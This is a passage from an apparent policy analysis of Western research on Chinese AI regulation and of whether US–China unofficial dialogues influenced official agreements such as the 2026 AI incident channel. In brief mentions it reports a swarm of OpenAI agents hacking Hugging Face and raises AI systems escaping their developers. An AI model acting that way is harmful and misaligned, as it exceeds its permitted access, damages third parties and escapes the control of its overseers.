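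The model is also meant to help with prediction. If rules tend to follow worry in state media and policy documents, analysts should watch for new worries. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, reports that fear of losing work to AI has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, add that the balance between control and growth shifts with how China's leaders see the economy and their country's technical standing. A worry is presumably less likely to become a strict rule when leaders think China is falling behind.

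### Checking the text against practice

The registry also shows why reading the law is not enough. The regulation requires a company to file basic facts about its algorithm within ten working days of starting to use it. But after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC began accepting filings for generative AI only once it was satisfied that the model was safe. This turned the registry into something close to a licensing system, a change that the 2023 regulation on generative AI did not mention.

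Sheehan found more evidence in a user manual on the registry's website. Its screenshots show that the CAC asks companies for a list of training datasets and a security report. The CAC keeps most of this information private, but Meituan, one of the delivery companies, says in its public filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. An engineering manager at one of the two companies told Sheehan that changing the algorithm had become a top priority. The rule was vague, but it seems to have changed what the companies did. It is doubtful that the riders benefited much, though Sheehan had only anecdotal evidence that their work was still gruelling.

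### Beliefs the research has corrected

Sheehan found little sign that Xi personally decided the content of China's first AI regulations, although many outsiders assume that he decides AI policy himself. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for these regulations, and Sheehan could trace many of the provisions to academics or think tanks. Xi does set the general direction, and nobody will write a rule that contradicts him. This is encouraging for funders, because foreigners can meet the scholars who advise on drafts far more easily than they can meet Xi.

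In 2024 Sheehan collected evidence against a second common belief, that China has no interest in catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The evidence included warnings by Gao Wen and other leading scientists, as well as a clause from the Third Plenum, a July 2024 meeting at which Party leaders set economic and social policy. The clause called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant protecting the public from large-scale threats, not censorship, because the clause followed passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section dealt with AI-generated content.

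The Party's explanations were less clear. An official guide to the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, but not the dangers that Western safety researchers usually discuss. A later article in the *People's Daily* called for research on "frontier safety technology". Sheehan therefore left open which risks the Party had in mind and what it would do about them, and suggested watching whether China created an institution for frontier AI safety. CnAISDA appeared six months later, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it mainly represents China abroad. By Sheehan's test, this was a step, but a smaller one than the United States or Britain took when they set up institutes that test models.

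The third correction concerns China's response to Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development, made in an essay that also called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. In September 2026, after China's foreign ministry and state media attacked the proposal, some commentators concluded that Beijing had rejected all cooperation on safety. In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Zhuang and Sheehan (2026) found that the official attacks were mostly about how Amodei had described China. Among people in China's wider technology and policy world, some doubted Amodei's motives or thought a slowdown impractical, while a few influential experts were privately interested in the idea.

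The difference between doubt and rejection matters because a negotiator can try to answer doubts. But readers cannot check the private conversations, and Chinese experts who talk to Carnegie may well be more open to a slowdown than their colleagues.

Specialists also disagree about whether China is seriously trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that several American experts used to insist it was not, but became less certain after a transcript leaked of a May 2026 meeting at which DeepSeek's founder described AGI as his goal. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms are more committed to AGI than most people believe. Sheehan stressed that Xi sees AI as a tool for improving many industries. Both could be right, because Chinese companies and leaders may have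 different goals.

### Translations, newsletters and advice

Carnegie mostly publishes analysis, while Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also translates Chinese documents. For example, it translated the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft that Chinese legal scholars circulated in March 2024. The draft would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases. CSET links to an archived copy of the Chinese text, which a university institute had posted on WeChat, so readers can still check the translation if the post disappears.

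The translator's notes prevent at least one serious misreading. The draft would cover some AI activities "outside the PRC" that affect China's national security. CSET explains that the Chinese term includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as well as foreign countries. Without the note, a reader might assume the draft treated a developer in Taipei like one in Beijing.

Stanford University's DigiChina project combines translation with commentary. In August 2023 it published an earlier scholars' draft, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and asked five specialists to discuss it. The draft would have created a national AI office and a "negative list" of activities that need a government permit. In Webster and Zhou's *Forum*, the specialists pointed out that the draft's effect would depend on what went on the list, which was left open. One of them, Qiheng Chen, noted that the draft had no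 separate provision for open-source models.

Graham Webster, DigiChina's editor, also warned against treating such drafts as forecasts. Scholars wrote a draft privacy law for the government in 2005, but the effort stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Sheehan wrote in July 2023 that a draft of the national AI law might come out later that year or in 2024. Scholars, not the legislature, wrote the drafts that CSET and DigiChina translated in those years.

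ChinAI is a much smaller operation, a newsletter in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, translates Chinese writing about AI roughly once a week. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* presents a Chinese article on why the country's internet companies spend about a tenth as much on capital investment as their American competitors. Articles like this show Western readers what Chinese people say to each other about their own weaknesses but might not volunteer at a dialogue.

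In an essay for ChinaTalk that Thompson quotes, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to develop through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Qian suggests that these expectations reflect what each country already has, which is factories in China and computer chips in the United States. An American who warns a Chinese delegation about a sudden "intelligence explosion" may therefore be describing something that few of them expect.

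IAPS is closer to the dialogues than the others, and its list of topics for Track II meetings is a practical guide for organisers. Oliver Guest, who helped write the list, also co-wrote the CnAISDA study, which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

### Who uses the work

The best evidence that officials use this research comes from CSET. In 2021 CSET said that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service had cited its research in reports, and that former staff had moved to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. This is CSET's own account, and it does not separate work on China from work on other subjects. A citation does not show that the research changed a decision. The former staff may be more important than the citations, since they can explain a Chinese document to a colleague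 when it matters.

In written testimony for a hearing of the House Select Committee on China in April 2026, Chan argued that distillation of American models does not fully explain the progress of Chinese laboratories, citing a Carnegie chart by Sheehan and Zhuang on Chinese researchers at a leading AI conference. The chart was about talent, not about how China regulates AI. The same committee has questioned American nonprofits about Chinese influence, so research can evidently reach lawmakers who might send a dialogue organiser a letter of inquiry.

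Outside government, the slowdown debate of 2026 created a sudden demand for people who know China. Thompson had noticed that people in the AI industry would say they were not China experts and then defend a strategy that depended on what China would do. He spent two weeks consulting a dozen specialists, including Sheehan. BlueDot Impact has also used Sheehan's 2023 paper as reading for its AI safety courses, so some newcomers to the field will have learned about Chinese regulation from it.

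### What limits the research

The most basic problem for researchers is access to the people who shape Chinese policy. In 2023 Sheehan described the Chinese debate over AI rules as unusually open, partly because the subject was technical and ministries had not yet settled into fixed positions. He also wrote that more and more subjects had become politically sensitive under Xi. He later told Thompson that AI had since become the technology China's leaders care about most. The openness may therefore not last. The revised Counter-Espionage Law gives advisers another reason not to discuss unfinished drafts with foreigners. Sheehan and Zhuang could still find influential people to talk to in 2026, but a researcher without their contacts might not.

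Few people have the language, legal knowledge and technical background for this work, and the same names keep appearing. Ben Murphy edited CSET's translation of the 2024 draft and had contributed to the translation of the 2023 one. The lawyer Hunter Dorwart helped with the 2023 translation and then commented on the draft for DigiChina. Concordia AI organised that translation, and its employee Jason Zhou edited it and wrote one of the comments. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) carries a note that DigiChina had not checked the text for accuracy. When several Western publications agree about a Chinese document, they may be relying on the same few readers, though none of this is improper.

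This research also goes out of date quickly. Sheehan's 2023 paper described a draft regulation that would have required everything a chatbot wrote to be "true and accurate". Shortly after the paper came out, the CAC issued a much less restrictive final version, and Carnegie had to add a note to the paper.

Funding is also concentrated. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists only one donor of more than $10 million, Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Open Philanthropy increased its grant by $42 million, bringing CSET's total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. That is over 35 times the recorded total for SAIF and IDAIS, although CSET studies much more than China. DigiChina has depended on the Ford Foundation, which gave it $350,000 for the two years to June 2022. Webster said in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster* that the grant would "keep the lights on". ChinAI gives everyone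 the same content and asks readers for voluntary subscriptions, so it doesn't rely on any single donor, but it depends heavily on Ding's spare time.

CSET says it chooses its own research topics, partly in response to questions from policymakers, and requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest. A large funder can still influence a field by choosing which kinds of projects to support. If Open Philanthropy pays for research because it worries about catastrophe, scholars have a reason to look for Chinese views on catastrophe and may neglect censorship or surveillance. Sheehan's work is some evidence against this, since he has written at length about delivery riders, deepfakes and jobs.

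Sheehan complained in 2023 that foreigners either dismissed Chinese regulations as meaningless or used them as a political prop. His example was Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who called China's efforts a "wake up call to the nation" while promoting his own plans to regulate AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of an AI race has distorted debate in the US and China and crowded out useful policy.

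People who favour cooperation can be selective as well. In DigiChina's forum, Zhou, whose employer promotes international cooperation on AI safety, saw the draft law's provisions on human control as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were converging. The writer Johanna Costigan used the same draft to criticise America's lack of regulation and the Western preoccupation with doomsday. Both readings have some support in the text, so funders have good reason to pay for full translations as well as analysis.

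## What reached governments and Chinese institutions

In September 2026 two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published proposals for managing AI crises, including a hotline. About two weeks later, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dates alone don't show that the proposals led to the agreement.

Attribution is the question of how much of an outcome the funded activity caused. Four things help to settle it:

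- whether the idea came up in unofficial talks before either government adopted it;
- whether participants took it to officials;
- whether officials say that this helped;
- whether the governments would probably have done the same thing anyway.

Influence is documented if an official or a written record confirms it. It is plausible if nobody in government has confirmed a link, but the idea came up in the talks first or participants had a clear route to decision-makers. It is unsupported if the only evidence is timing or the organisers' hopes, or if both governments already held the position.

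Sarah Beran told NPR that Track II meetings were used to restart the US–China military talks. Her account is good evidence because, as a senior White House official, she was in a position to know, and she said which ideas the meetings had helped with. The public evidence on the AI agreements is weaker.

### The official talks since 2023

| Date | What the governments did | Influence of unofficial talks |
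|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI | Plausible |
| May 2024 | Officials met in Geneva | Unsupported |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Plausible |
| May 2024 to May 2026 | No official meetings on AI risk | None visible |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue | Unsupported |
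| September 2026 | The dialogue began, and the two sides agreed on an incident channel | Plausible for the channel |
| November 2026 | Washington reported a pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions | Unsupported |

When Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 that their officials should discuss AI, Biden said little about the plan. But Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) reported that the administration was already pushing hard for international norms on military AI. Julian Gewirtz, then a senior China official on the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the White House had pressed Beijing to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, also raised it with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, so on this account US officials persuaded Beijing.

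A participant in unofficial talks told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's results without those talks. American officials had asked retired officers to sound out Beijing before the summit, so they evidently thought outsiders could learn something useful. But the participant was judging talks that he or she had been part of.

The case for influence on the Geneva meeting of 14 May 2024 is weaker. Brookings had promised in April that its dialogue with Tsinghua would support both governments, but that does not show that it did. Harjani (2024), in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, writes that mid-level officials attended and that the meeting was not aimed at substantive outcomes. The two delegations also arrived with different ideas of its purpose, so any briefings from participants in the unofficial talks had not led them to a shared one.

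### The nuclear understanding

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Biden and Xi agree on human control of nuclear weapons* (Çıtak, 2024) reports that China had not taken this position before. Supporters of unofficial talks cite this agreement more often than any other result, and several people have claimed or assigned credit for it.

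At a webinar two months later, Brookings (2025) said that human control of nuclear launches was one of the points agreed in its dialogue with Tsinghua, and that it was "proud" the presidents had endorsed this point. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, credited the dialogue's glossary for the presidents' understanding. Concordia AI instead says the official meeting in Geneva "produced" it. But that meeting had not sought a substantive outcome, so Concordia's account, like Forrest's, seems to rest mainly on the order of events.

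The Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed on the principle of human control of nuclear weapons by April 2024 at the latest, before the presidents did. By then, however, the idea was common among specialists. In November 2023, experts told Breaking Defense that nuclear command could be a key point of agreement, and Beijing was showing signs of interest. A week after the Geneva meeting, Harjani suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for future official talks. The dialogue dates from 2019, so its members may have discussed the principle in private long before any of this.

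Participants were well placed to reach officials. Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, had been in charge of policy at the Pentagon, and Fu Ying had been a vice foreign minister. Before another unofficial meeting, in Thailand in May 2024, the retired general Jack Shanahan told DefenseScoop that he took part because he wanted such talks to inform decisions on subjects like AI in nuclear command. The record lacks an account of a particular briefing and what a government did differently afterwards.

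Gewirtz's interview with ChinaTalk comes closest to an official's assessment. He was unsure whether the Americans had worn down a reluctant Beijing or persuaded it, but he credited pressure from the White House either way.

His account does not rule out a contribution from the dialogue. He was talking about getting AI safety onto the leaders' agenda, not about the nuclear understanding, and a former official will not list every influence in a short interview. Still, Beran volunteered that unofficial talks had helped with the military channel, so former officials are willing to credit outsiders who they think helped.

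The promise also required little of either president, since neither had to cancel a weapon or a research programme. Concordia AI reports that Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua CISS, considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of putting more AI into nuclear and related systems. If both governments already intended to keep launch decisions in human hands, they could have agreed on the same wording without help.

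Beijing took a year to go from showing interest to making a joint statement. Someone had to convince Chinese leaders that the American proposal was not a trap, and a former vice foreign minister who had discussed the subject with Americans for years was well placed to do it. The unofficial talks plausibly made it easier for Beijing to accept something Washington already wanted. That is their most likely contribution, and it would have been worth a few million dollars. The stronger claim that the presidents agreed because of the dialogue is unsupported.

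The declaration "did not amount to a formal agreement", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, and it does not specify what human control requires. For example, an officer who approves a launch in two minutes based on an AI system's warning is in control only in a narrow sense.

### Two years without official talks

The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026. According to ChinaTalk, Gewirtz thinks the Trump administration did not want to, because Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked the idea of AI safety. Unofficial meetings continued during these two years but did not bring the governments back to official talks, at least while Washington was uninterested. This is a rough test of whether such meetings can sway reluctant governments. In January 2026, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy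 of Social Sciences, publicly called for official talks to resume, without visible effect.

Gewirtz attributes the change to Mythos, a model from Anthropic with advanced hacking abilities. In the weeks before the May summit, Anthropic briefed officials on what Mythos could do, and the administration began to take the danger seriously. Matt Sheehan said in the same conversation that Washington seemed to be pushing the subject, though he had no inside information. If they are right, alarm about Mythos produced the change in about a month, after two years of meetings had failed to do so.

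The meetings may have had more effect on what the two governments did next. According to Concordia AI, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS proposed narrow projects on 12 May, the day before Trump arrived in Beijing, including exchanges on how to test AI models and a way to communicate about AI incidents. By November the governments had agreed on an incident channel, and the American side expected to exchange testing methods. Officials who suddenly needed an agenda could draw on the work of people who had been discussing these subjects since 2019.

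### The incident channel

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that talks could begin within eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. On 20 September he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and afterwards told reporters that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive".

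Xi then visited Washington. On 26 September both governments confirmed they would set up the channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next meeting would take place by November. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

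The proposals from the Brookings–Tsinghua participants had come out earlier that month. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wanted red lines around nuclear weapons and a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worried that one country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity and the other might mistake the response for an attack. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

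According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, the dialogue's work helps inform official discussions, but neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals. The governments then adopted a channel similar to the proposed hotline, but none of the red lines. Jiang had proposed a military hotline, whereas this channel came out of talks led by the US Treasury.

There were other reasons to want a channel. In July, a swarm of 700 AI agents from OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After that, anyone who knew about the Cold War hotline could have thought of an AI version. The dialogue could plausibly have had influence, because its members had access to officials and had worked on exactly this problem, but someone would probably have had the basic idea without them.

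The dialogues could have more effect on the details of a hotline. Sun told Lim and Kok that the channel would need named contacts, a system for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. When the governments publish such rules, outsiders can compare them with what the dialogues proposed. A close match on an unusual category of incident would be much better evidence of influence than the existence of a hotline.

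The channel may also fail in a crisis. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and Chinese officials refused calls about a suspected spy balloon in 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited by AsiaOne, says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response. That can take days, while Jiang's automated cyberattack could be over in minutes. The plan also leaves out AI companies, which would often be the first to know that one of their systems had escaped.

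### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent gave a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs unofficial dialogues. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two governments to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. In May, Sheehan had recommended working-level talks on testing, partly because he thought Chinese laboratories were far behind American ones in checking for severe risks. Siddiqui and colleagues had also proposed the subject for official talks in 2025. These proposals could plausibly have influenced the plan, though Bessent was making a forecast, not announcing an agreement.

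Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said on his return that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

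The Chinese account does not mention the military pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says only that Xi wanted the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. American and Chinese accounts had differed before. The White House said in September that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but in November Xinhua was still calling it artificial intelligence. Until Beijing confirms the pledge, it is safer to treat it as only the American account of the conversation.

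Neither government has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A commander could approve an attack and then release drones that choose their own targets. This would satisfy Bessent's rule because a human launched the operation, even though nobody would approve the individual strikes. Jiang had warned in September that the two countries might use the same language about human control to justify different amounts of machine autonomy, and had asked them to agree on a definition first.

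This pledge is hard to credit to unofficial talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed in 2024 that weapons using AI need human oversight, but both governments already said much the same in their policies. China's disarmament ambassador repeated in June 2026 that weapons should stay under human control.

In September, Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while officials discussed them, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). But on 20 November he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as reported in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

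### How China got its counterpart to an AI safety institute

Chinese institutions are harder to observe than summits, but Singer and colleagues have closely traced the history of one, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted at an event alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They describe it as a victory for a small group of well-connected experts who had long warned about catastrophic risks, four of whom they profile.

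| Person | Position in China | Foreign contacts before the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Leads Tsinghua's College of AI; received a public letter of praise from Xi | Convened IDAIS; co-wrote an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks |
| Xue Lan | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet | Signed IDAIS statements; co-wrote the same article |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister | Helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue; signed IDAIS statements |
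| Zeng Yi | Member of a national committee on AI governance | Signed the first IDAIS statement; briefed the UN Security Council |

All four had therefore taken part in talks that private foundations helped fund. Fu is not on CnAISDA's website, but she announced its launch in Paris and wrote a newspaper article presenting it as China's equivalent of foreign AI safety institutes.

The talks did not necessarily produce CnAISDA. Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, and in 2021 China's science ministry called for AI to remain under human control in its published ethical norms. The biggest foreign influence seems to have been the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced their own institutes. According to Singer and colleagues, this gave Chinese experts an opening to set up a counterpart.

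China showed little sign of creating a national AI safety institute until June 2024, when Max Tegmark raised the subject at a conference in Beijing and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically. The Communist Party's call in July for a system to supervise AI safety encouraged them further. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed to become the national institute, and some put up websites. The government avoided choosing a winner by combining existing institutions into a network.

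By the time of the Paris summit, ten jurisdictions had launched AI safety institutes. China had a strong reason to join them regardless of what its scientists had discussed with foreigners. Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly so that China would have a place in international discussions. The claim that private dialogues caused China to create the body is unsupported.

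It is more plausible that the dialogues affected what CnAISDA discusses. Its launch document discussed catastrophic and existential risks, whereas France and India did not mention that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their institutes in January 2025. The document's English version calls for scientific consensus on "red lines" and for "early warning thresholds", which were the central ideas of the IDAIS statements from Beijing and Venice. Yao, Xue and Fu had signed the Venice statement five months before the launch.

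Differences between the English and Chinese versions of the document weaken this evidence. The Chinese version calls for early warning of dangerous systems but does not mention thresholds, so the English text is closer to the IDAIS wording than the text Chinese officials would read. The organisation's name also differs, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. Many of the same people were involved in both efforts, so the shared vocabulary shows that the founders brought their ideas into an organisation with government support, but not that they convinced anyone else in the government.

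CnAISDA can represent China abroad, advise the government, and give foreign institutes someone to contact. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. The British institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. Several of CnAISDA's members test AI models, but the association does not appear to do so itself, and there is no sign that it can make a Chinese company submit to a test or delay a release. Its relationship with the government was also unclear, although Fu said it had official support.

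### Other changes in Chinese policy

Chinese leaders have shown more concern about advanced AI since CnAISDA's launch. At a study session in April 2025, the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for systems to monitor AI, warn of danger and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues say that CnAISDA's founders may be influencing the leadership's thinking. This is plausible because academics in China often advise senior leaders, but the public account of the session does not show whose advice the leaders took.

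The evidence on industry commitments is more concrete. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to write safety frameworks with thresholds for action. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. An industry alliance guided by a Chinese ministry later produced a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Singer and colleagues give this as an example of a foreign idea being adopted in China, but the idea came from an official summit. The best argument that privately funded dialogues contributed is that Zhipu's chief executive had signed the IDAIS red lines two months before Seoul, though he may already have been worried about AI.

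Technical standards are another route into Chinese institutions. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Zhou Bowen, whose Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted an IDAIS meeting, leads a new working group on AI safety standards. The 2025 edition of a national framework on AI risks also covers misuse and loss of control at greater length than the first. When Sheehan asked people involved what the change meant, they said safety was on the agenda but they had not decided what to think about it. He attributes the shift largely to progress in AI and partly to groups inside China that keep raising the issue.

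The most striking recent text, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could leave AI with goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The journal did not call for slower development, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. A link between the article and the funded talks is unsupported. The idea has been common among Western safety researchers for years, but they publish it openly, so a Party writer could have found it without attending a dialogue.

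### Contacts that lasted

Some of the value of these grants may lie in participants knowing whom to contact. Repeat participation is easy to document. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has met 14 times since 2019, and in the summer of 2026 David Edelman and Xiao Qian appeared together at a UN conference in Geneva to discuss what seven years of it had taught them (Brookings (2026) published the transcript of a conversation about the dialogue). In a China Daily report on the dialogue's achievements, Kahl named the glossary as a key outcome and Dong Ting spoke of learning why the two sides define things differently, neither of which depends on a change in government policy.

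It is harder to show that anyone has used these contacts when it mattered. The Hugging Face hack in July would have been a natural occasion to use them, because Chinese experts must have wanted to know what had happened and whether it could happen to them. Funders could ask their grantees whether any participant contacted a counterpart that week, and what came of it.

The influence of joint writing is easier to trace. Besides the *Science* article by Yao, Xue and Western colleagues, Chinese experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin advised on it, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was on the writing team. According to Concordia AI, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the report in May 2026 to argue that managing AI's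 risks had become a global issue. This is a documented case of a jointly written text reaching an influential Chinese institution. But the British government organised the report, so private funders can claim at most to have supported some of the people who worked on it.

The Singapore Consensus, the statement of research priorities from the April 2025 conference in Singapore, raises the same difficulty because Singapore's government convened the conference. A government outside the US–China rivalry can evidently bring scientists together without much help from foundations. But Hu Naying and Saad Siddiqui, who both signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, also took part in the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus. Their continued contact is documented, and IDAIS plausibly helped sustain it, but they might have met through Singapore anyway.

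The Safe AI Forum took part in the March 2026 workshop at Fudan University, which suggests that it has relationships in China beyond its own dialogues. Connections at Fudan are useful because Jiang Tianjiao and Cai Cuihong both work there. Attendance alone does not show that the workshop affected their proposals or anyone else's.

The claim that participants go on to government jobs has the least support. Former CSET staff have moved into the National Security Council and Congress, but CSET is a research centre, not a dialogue. Most of the best-known Americans in the AI dialogues, including Kahl, Edelman and Shanahan, served in government before they joined. They may know whom to brief, but their former colleagues also leave office, and a new administration may not be willing to talk to them. The Chinese side has less need for participants to move into government, because Xue and Zeng hold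 advisory posts while they attend.
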